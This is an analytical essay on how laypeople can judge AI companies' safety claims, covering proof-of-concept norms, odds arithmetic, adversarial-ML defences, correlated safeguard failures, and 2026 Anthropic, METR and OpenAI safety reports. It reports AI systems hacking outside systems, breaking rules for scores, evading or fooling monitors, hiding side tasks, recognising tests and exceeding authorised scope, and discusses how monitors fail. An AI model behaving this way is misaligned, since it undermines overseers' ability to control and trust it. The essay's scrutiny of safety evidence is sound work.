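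Permanence makes a loss worse, but not more probable. The reply therefore justifies a stricter design standard for AI, but not a higher estimate of the chance of catastrophe. It does weaken the comparison with banks, though. Fraud losses stay low partly because banks can detect a theft, reverse the payment and cancel the card. If people couldn't correct a very capable AI's mistakes in a similar way, we could infer little from the banks' experience about how much harm the AI's flaws would do.

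### Show a working failure

The security industry has a norm for dealing with exaggerated warnings, "POC || GTFO". POC stands for "proof of concept", a working demonstration of an attack. The two bars mean "or", and the remaining letters are a rude way of telling someone to leave. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), a blogger who writes as lc recommends the norm to people who worry about AI. (A "wordcel" is someone who is good with words and not much else.)

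According to lc, people in security have incentives to report too many dangers. Nobody notices when a company isn't hacked, but a breach makes whoever predicted it look wise, and people forget false alarms within a few years. The safest way to gain a reputation is therefore to list everything that could go wrong. Alarming discoveries also raise researchers' pay, and the field attracts people who already think security is a serious problem. These effects can distort a field even if everyone in it is honest, and lc describes the alignment researchers they have met as extraordinarily sincere.

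It is also easy to imagine attacks that don't work. Beginners are often surprised by how many of their attacks "almost" succeed, which happens because the defenders have already thought of them. Similarly, chess players say someone is "seeing ghosts" when they can't analyse a complicated position and imagine threats that aren't there.

To show how a demonstration helps, lc imagines two versions of a 1980s conversation between the programmer of fingerd, a real network program, and a man who has heard a little about computer security. In the first, the man warns that an attacker could overwrite the program's code by sending a message too long for the space set aside for it. They agree to make the code impossible to overwrite, and both think they have solved the problem. In the second, the programmer asks for a demonstration first. The man spends eight weeks building one and discovers that his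 original idea was wrong. The real danger is that a long message can redirect the program to instructions hidden in the message itself. They can now discuss a defence against an attack that works, though lc admits that a cleverer attack would later get around it.

A critic who demonstrates a failure gives stronger evidence than one who only describes it, and often learns something from doing it. But expecting critics to demonstrate failures works best when a demonstration is easy and harmless. A full demonstration that AI can permanently take control from humanity would itself be the catastrophe. We would expect not to have seen one yet whether or not the danger is real, so its absence is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1). In a footnote, lc acknowledges that many of Yudkowsky's predictions will come true only if everyone is dead.

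Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Their complaint is fair about any step in the book's argument that researchers could test safely, such as whether training leaves a model with goals its developers didn't intend. It is less fair about the last step, because a good theory can sometimes justify precautions without a full demonstration. In 2006, cryptographers held a conference on protecting codes from quantum computers, though the best demonstration of the threat had only factored 15 into 3 times 5. But they had a mathematical proof that a large enough quantum computer would break the codes, and nobody has a proof like that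 about AI.

Smaller demonstrations are possible, and lc accepts a failure in a sample program as a proof of concept. One commenter objected that only staff at the leading AI companies had models worth testing, but lc thought outsiders could demonstrate many of the predicted failures on publicly available models. Another commenter, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, said that most existing examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal were real but weak demonstrations, because they lacked important features of a system that deliberately deceives its developers. The attack on Hugging Face has since demonstrated much more strongly that AI agents will break rules to get a better score, though it did not show that they could defeat people determined to stop them.

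### The logistic success curve

In the dialogue, Mr Topaz, the head of the drone company, dismisses the worry that someone might trick the drones into handing over money, saying that nobody will program them to give money to just anyone. Coral's friend asks her to advise him, arguing that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that advice multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at a million to one, so advice that made his odds five times better would still leave them at 200,000 to one against. She would be much more interested in a project that began with a 15% chance.

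The name comes from the logistic curve, the S-shaped graph of probability against the logarithm of the odds. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same fivefold gain in the odds can raise the probability a great deal or almost not at all, depending on the starting point.

| Chance of success before | Odds before | Odds after a fivefold gain | Chance of success after |
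|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 200,000 | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| 15% | 15 to 85 | 75 to 85 | 47% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 95 to 1 | 99% |

If alignment were in the first row, reaching better than even odds would take nine separate fivefold gains, and it would make sense to give up on modest improvements and try to stop the project. If it were in the third row, one such gain would raise the chance of success by 32 percentage points, and ordinary safety research would be extremely valuable. Neither the arithmetic nor the security mindset shows which row alignment is in. The security mindset helps people find the assumptions a plan depends on, but it doesn't help them estimate the probability that each one is true.

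Coral bases her starting odds on her impression of Topaz, whom she has never met. One critic asked whether she could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once, and argued that someone with a real security mindset would doubt their own judgement more. The critic cited PayPal, which succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud, even though it hadn't expected fraud to be a problem when it started.

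A little doubt about Coral's assessment greatly raises the project's estimated chance of success. Suppose she is 99% sure of her assessment and would give the project a 15% chance if she were wrong. Its overall chance of success is then about 0.15%, 1,500 times her original figure. Topaz is fictional, and Yudkowsky does not say that alignment faces the same odds, so anyone who uses the curve to argue that safety research is hopeless has to defend the starting odds separately.

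### When a pessimist is wrong

In a 2023 podcast, Yudkowsky said that he was certainly wrong about something, but he did not expect his mistake to make alignment easier. People who build a rocket for the first time will be wrong about something too, he said, but it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

Pope thinks this comparison puts Yudkowsky in the wrong role. Yudkowsky is more like an outside commentator arguing that the rocket can't work than the engineer building it. A mistake by the engineer should make us less confident that the rocket will fly, but a mistake by the commentator should make us more confident. Most of Yudkowsky's beliefs about AI point towards disaster, so learning that one of them is false should, on average, make him less pessimistic.

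Conservation of expected evidence means that a pessimist who puts the risk at 90% can't expect every possible discovery to make her more worried. If she sees a 30% chance of finding a serious error that would lower her estimate to 76%, then finding none should raise it to 96%.

The best reply is that the effect of an error depends on which belief was wrong. Safety plans may rely on beliefs that pessimists and developers share. If they all assume that a model's written reasoning reveals what it is planning, and this turns out to be false, everyone should become more worried. Pope also describes a position on which refuting Yudkowsky's arguments would make survival look less likely. Someone might put humanity's chance of survival at one in a million on general grounds, then raise it to one in 10,000 because of those specific arguments. An error in them would be a reason to lower it again. Pope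 sees no sign that Yudkowsky reasons this way. Pope's main point seems right, because an error in an argument for doom is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk unless that estimate never depended on the argument.

To apply this to Yudkowsky, we would need to know which of his statements were predictions. One commenter on the 2026 post had read a good deal of his and MIRI's work, and understood it to say that an AI might improve itself to superintelligence within days or months, before anyone had built anything comparable. The commenter found this completely implausible, and says that relying on it would have led to bad predictions. People now tell the commenter that the scenario was never a prediction, only a possibility that MIRI's view allowed. Another commenter cites a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky takes no firm position on how fast AI will improve, but emphasises that people need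 to be able to deal with the fastest plausible case. If that is what he meant, he was setting a design standard that at least one careful reader mistook for a forecast.

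## How can a layperson judge a claim that an AI system is safe?

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what risks it thinks remain. Few laypeople can check the tests, and the company that wrote the card also sells the model. A layperson could instead ask whether the testers are good at finding failures, but Yudkowsky thinks that people who lack this skill usually can't tell who has it.

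### The Design Paradox

Coral, the security expert in his *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, borrows the investor Paul Graham's Design Paradox. People with good taste in user interfaces can tell who else designs good ones, but most heads of big companies lack that taste. If Samsung tried to hire another Steve Jobs, she says, it would end up with someone good at pretending to be Jobs in front of an executive who couldn't tell the difference. She expects companies to make the same mistake in security by hiring people who look sober and talk a lot about risk.

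Coral cites the many websites that require passwords to mix capital letters, small letters and numbers. "Password1!" satisfies this rule, although an attacker would try it early. "Correct horse battery staple" fails because it has no number, although four words picked at random from a list of 2,000 allow 16 trillion combinations. Customers and investors like the rule because they assume that a company that imposes such an inconvenience must care about security. Coral infers that nobody at these companies both understood the mistake and had the authority to correct it. That may go too far, since some companies might keep a useless rule because customers like it, but those customers would still be judging security by the wrong sign.

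One commenter on the dialogue gives a counterexample. A large maker of medical equipment decided that security had become important, and put a developer who had risen into management in charge of it. He hired consultants, took courses and went to hackers' conferences. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and recruit real security staff. The company needed a loyal, intelligent employee and enough patience to tolerate his mistakes, but it didn't need to be able to recognise security skill at the start.

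This is only one anecdote, and the teacher can't spend years at conferences. The commenter also adds two reservations. Security staff at another big company learned the same way, then left because they had too little influence there. The method also stops working if every company tries it at once, because the newcomers will mostly meet one another.

A layperson can use checks whose results anybody can see. One commenter suggests that the drone company in the dialogue should let people attack a sealed-off copy of its system and pay whoever breaks it. An investor who knows nothing about security could then see whether anyone had got the money. Someone replied that companies often refuse to pay for flaws that look unimportant to the person in charge, so the result again depends on the judgement of someone without the skill to assess them. Such a check works best if the rules define beforehand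 what counts as a break and somebody outside the company decides whether one has happened.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Research on image recognition shows that makers' own tests can provide little evidence that a system is safe. In a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a picture of a cat that a leading model recognised with 88% confidence. After changes too small for people to notice, the same model was 99% confident that the picture showed guacamole. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem over about ten years, many proposing defences. Carlini has repeatedly published papers showing that such defences don't work.

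One of Carlini's examples had appeared that year at a top computer security conference. The defended model classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. Under the paper's own attack, it scored 100% on a sample of images, which is odd because an attack should make a model worse. Carlini changed one character of the code and the score fell to 5%. Better defences exist. In 2020, they were improving steadily enough to suggest that models would soon classify about 90% of images correctly under attack, but by 2024 the best results had levelled off well below that.

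Honest researchers can produce a broken defence, because they test it against the attacks they have thought of and keep adjusting it until it passes. Suppose one proposed defence in ten is sound, and 99% of sound defences and 90% of broken ones pass their developers' tests. A pass then raises the chance that a defence is sound from 10% to only 11%. If a skilled outsider then attacks it and fails, and broken defences survive such an attack 10% of the time, the chance rises to 55%.

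Carlini can find out within two days whether a defence for image recognition works, but he doesn't think anyone can do the same for a language model. The correct label for a picture of a cat is clear, whereas nobody has a mathematical definition of, say, instructions for building a bomb. He allows that text may be easier to defend, because it offers an attacker fewer possibilities than the pixels of an image do, but he wouldn't be able to tell whether someone had succeeded. He also concedes that his field may have set itself too hard a task by assuming an attacker who had complete access to the model and could change any pixel.

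He thinks his warning also applies to a model that might learn to deceive its users without any attacker. He argues that if someone trying hard to make a system misbehave can't do it, the system won't misbehave by chance either. This holds only if the attacker searched in the right places. People who spend a week trying to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot learn little about what the same model would do on a long task on a company's computers.

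### Six questions

The teacher can't repeat Carlini's tests, but she can find out whether someone like him has tried to break a system. She can put that question, and five others, to any claim that an AI system is safe, without having to recognise talent:

1. What exactly is the claim, and for which uses?
2. Which facts have to be true for it to hold?
3. Who tried to break the system, with what access and what incentive?
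4. Did the developers decide in advance which result would count as a failure?
5. Could the safeguards fail together?
6. What happens if one of the assumptions is false?

In some industries, engineers answer the first two questions in a written safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used these arguments long before AI companies took an interest in them. The context matters because a model that is safe for helping with homework may not be safe with permission to change a bank's software. The answer to the second question is what Yudkowsky calls the safety story. A reader who can't judge the facts in that story can still notice which ones depend entirely on the company's word.

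The tester's access and incentives affect how much a layperson can learn from a failed attack. Someone who can read a model's reasoning and switch off its safeguards will find more than someone typing into a chat window. A researcher who builds his reputation by breaking systems will probably search harder than an employee whose product is due next week. It also helps to know whether the person who finds a problem can delay the release. Coral warns that an adviser with little standing has to win an argument every time she wants a safer choice, and will eventually run out of goodwill.

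The fourth question matters because passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the developers can change the passing score after seeing the result. Suppose an acceptable model has a 95% chance of passing and a dangerous one has a 30% chance. If the developers fixed the passing score beforehand, a pass raises the probability that the model is acceptable from 50% to 76%. But if there is a 50% chance that they respond to a failure by lowering the passing score enough for the model to pass, acceptable models pass 97.5% of the time and dangerous ones 65% of the time. A reported pass then raises the probability only to 60%.

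The last question applies Coral's test for the drone company, which is whether anyone would notice a failure in time and be able to make up for the loss. If not, the teacher should want much better evidence for the assumption.

### When safeguards share a weakness

Suppose a company has three safeguards: tests before release, a monitor that watches what the model does, and a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Each fails to stop a certain kind of misbehaviour 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

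But suppose half of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, such as a model that can tell when people are checking on it. That cause then defeats all three safeguards 5% of the time, fifty times as often as all three would fail if they were independent. As with the hidden keys to the password file, adding more safeguards with the same weakness can't bring the risk below 5%.

| Safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time | Chance that all of them fail |
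|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three, with a tenth of each one's failures from a shared cause | 1.1% |
| Three, with half of each one's failures from a shared cause | 5.0% |
| Four, with half of each one's failures from a shared cause | 5.0% |
| The three in the third row, plus one that does not share their weakness | 0.5% |

By contrast, a safeguard that works differently cuts the risk to a tenth. The teacher therefore learns little from a company advertising several layers of protection until she knows what could get past all of them.

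Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a real example of a shared cause. In four tests of hacking ability, all built by the same outside partner, Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public versions. One false assumption about the network undermined several tests, so the four incidents are weaker evidence about the models than four unrelated ones would have been.

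Anthropic's first search for such incidents was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but the AI agents running it missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. In August, while collecting material to share with the evaluators at METR, Anthropic found the missing transcripts and a fourth incident in them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

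That was a very wide search, but Claude was reviewing Claude's behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, argues that when the AI models grading a system come largely from the same family as the system, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some of the verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, but not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

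Monitoring can have a hidden common assumption as well. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost at once. This is reassuring as long as models plan in writing that the monitors can read, and the writing is honest.

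Anthropic has since reported some evidence against that assumption. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but we would also expect it to find little if the model could evade it, so how far that result can be trusted depends on how well the model can be monitored.

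### Applying the questions to Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In one sentence in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for that model, Anthropic says the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low, for reasons it explained in August. Those reasons are in its *Risk Report* (2026), so the teacher has to read the two documents together. They answer the second question best, but the teacher has to take Anthropic's word for most of the third and fourth.

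The claim is reasonably specific, since it covers catastrophic harm from misalignment and not every way the model could do damage. In the same summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This can be true without contradicting the claim, but a reader who shortened the claim to "Opus 5.5 is safe" would miss it.

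"Low" is vaguer, since one reader may take it to mean 1% and another 0.01%. The teacher can learn more from how the word has changed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two earlier models "very low but not negligible". In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, because incidents in its hacking tests had made it less certain. The change is more credible than the rating itself, because a company gains nothing commercially by making its own rating worse.

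The Risk Report sets out what has to be true for its argument to hold in eight claims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected, that safeguards would probably stop most of the rest, and that Anthropic has thought of the important threats. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, for example that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. This is close to what Yudkowsky asks designers to write down, and critics can say which claim they doubt. But several of the claims, such as "threat modeling is sufficient", are closer to the conclusion Anthropic wants than to the neutral facts he recommends. The Risk Report also came out before Opus 5.5, so readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement that the argument still applies.

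A layperson can ask who tried to break the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a firm called Frontier Design as outside evaluators. METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that METR studied how much the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment, so METR did not check the verdict on misalignment. It had ten business days of access. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 got the best score of any model on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. That is Anthropic's own test, and the number of scenarios could impress a layperson in the same way as a password rule. Anthropic says its alignment testing still has limits.

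The fourth question has a better answer for research than for misalignment. Anthropic says its measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research, which is a claim an outsider can dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for instance, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The one-sentence verdict on misalignment gives no such threshold, so a reader can't tell what result would have changed "low" to something worse.

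A company can also change its thresholds. The Risk Report lists new versions of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but the teacher would want to know whether it changed them before or after seeing the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes the same complaint about a later model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He asks what higher score would have triggered the threshold for new biological weapons, and thinks Anthropic's assessments of added risk rest on "vibes". He still believes this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

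Anthropic is fairly open about how its safeguards could fail together, though readers still have to guess how large the overlap is. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may also understand its monitoring better than it has assumed. The first possibility weakens the evidence that the models are aligned, and the second weakens the protection Anthropic would rely on if they weren't. One underlying ability could cause both, as in the third row of the table. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the company also disclosed that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Grading may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less reliable too.

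The Risk Report partly addresses what happens if an assumption is false. Anthropic considers reversible and irreversible threats separately, and says how confident it is in its safeguards for different kinds of misalignment. It thinks the safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts. It thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and affects everything a model does, which is the case it considers least probable.

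Readers who accept every sentence of the argument can still put very different numbers on these words. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, there is a 0.3% chance that a model has such misalignment and the safeguards would not stop it from causing a catastrophe. If the phrases mean 5% and 55%, the chance is about 2.3%, more than seven times as high.

### What outside evaluators add

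Outside evaluators have less reason than the company to overlook a problem, and preparing for their review can lead the company to find problems itself. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident only because it was preparing to show transcripts to METR. METR's reviews show that the value of an evaluator's agreement with the company depends on what the evaluator could see.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the review closest to the verdict on Opus 5.5. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Such reviewers can judge whether an argument makes sense, but they have to take its evidence on trust. Anthropic shared more for two other reviews. It gave METR an unredacted report and other materials for the *Review of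 the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in the spring about Claude Opus 4.6. For the November review of automated research, it provided a private version of the Risk Report and extensive unpublished data.

Suppose the teacher thinks a company's claim is 80% likely to be true. Reviewers who see only the written argument might endorse 95% of true claims and 70% of false ones, because people can argue well for something false. Their endorsement should raise her confidence to 84%. If reviewers with access to the data would also endorse 95% of true claims but only 30% of false ones, their endorsement should raise it to 93% instead.

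The company's control over the text matters too. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR drafted the summary of its tests on Opus 5.5, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final version. By November, METR had better terms, under which Anthropic could redact only non-public information and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions affected METR's findings.

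If a company can veto publication of a review, a favourable review that appears is still about as informative as it would be without the veto, because the company has no reason to block good news. This assumes the reviewers didn't soften it to get it published. But if no review appears, the reader can't tell whether nobody looked or somebody found a serious problem. She also needs to know how many reviews the company arranged, since one favourable review means less if the company arranged five and published only that one.

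METR tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, so it did not risk losing a fee by reporting bad news. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to test the next model, and Anthropic could offer less access if it disliked a review. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to want good reviews, especially now that it has filed an S-1, the document American companies submit before selling shares to the public. Even so, METR has published criticism. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises one of METR's responses to the Risk Report as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

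### Safety cases and a cancelled release at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce safety cases. Such a rule would help a layperson with the first two questions, because a company would have to state what it claims and what the claim depends on. It would not by itself answer the third and fourth. Someone would also have to judge the finished documents, and the Design Paradox applies to regulators too, since an official who can't tell a sound argument from an impressive one may reward a safety case for its length.

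Much therefore depends on the evidence in a safety case. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that it can't test a model in every situation and has to rely on more limited checks. It plans to make "adversarial auditing" a core source of evidence for its safety cases. In these audits, AI agents with a lot of computing power look for ways to make a model misbehave and adapt to its responses. This is closer to what Carlini does than a fixed list of tests is, and it has already caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records. But auditors that are similar to the model they examine may share its blind spots.

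OpenAI also reports that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when people are watching. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in practice. The teacher can therefore take such scores as some evidence that one model behaves better than another, but not as a measure of how often either will misbehave.

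Also in September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Giving up a launch costs money, so the decision shows that at least one bad result could stop a release and that somebody had the authority to act on it. If a company released every model whatever the tests showed, a release would be no evidence of safety. If it released 90% of acceptable models and half of the dangerous ones, an acceptable model would be 1.8 times as likely to be released as a dangerous one (the likelihood ratio).

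One cancelled launch doesn't show what test results would lead OpenAI to cancel others, or whether it decided that beforehand. Its system cards for the later GPT-6.2 include tests of whether agents get around explicit refusals or attack systems outside their task, which is similar to the problem with GPT-6.1. The teacher should look for a passing score that OpenAI set before running those tests.

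David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra. He then resigned, saying that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that the problem lies deeper than particular rules. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't even especially worried about human extinction. Robinson's resignation is a reason not to treat a thorough system card as proof of a careful company, though it doesn't refute any particular claim in the reports, and he may be wrong about the industry.
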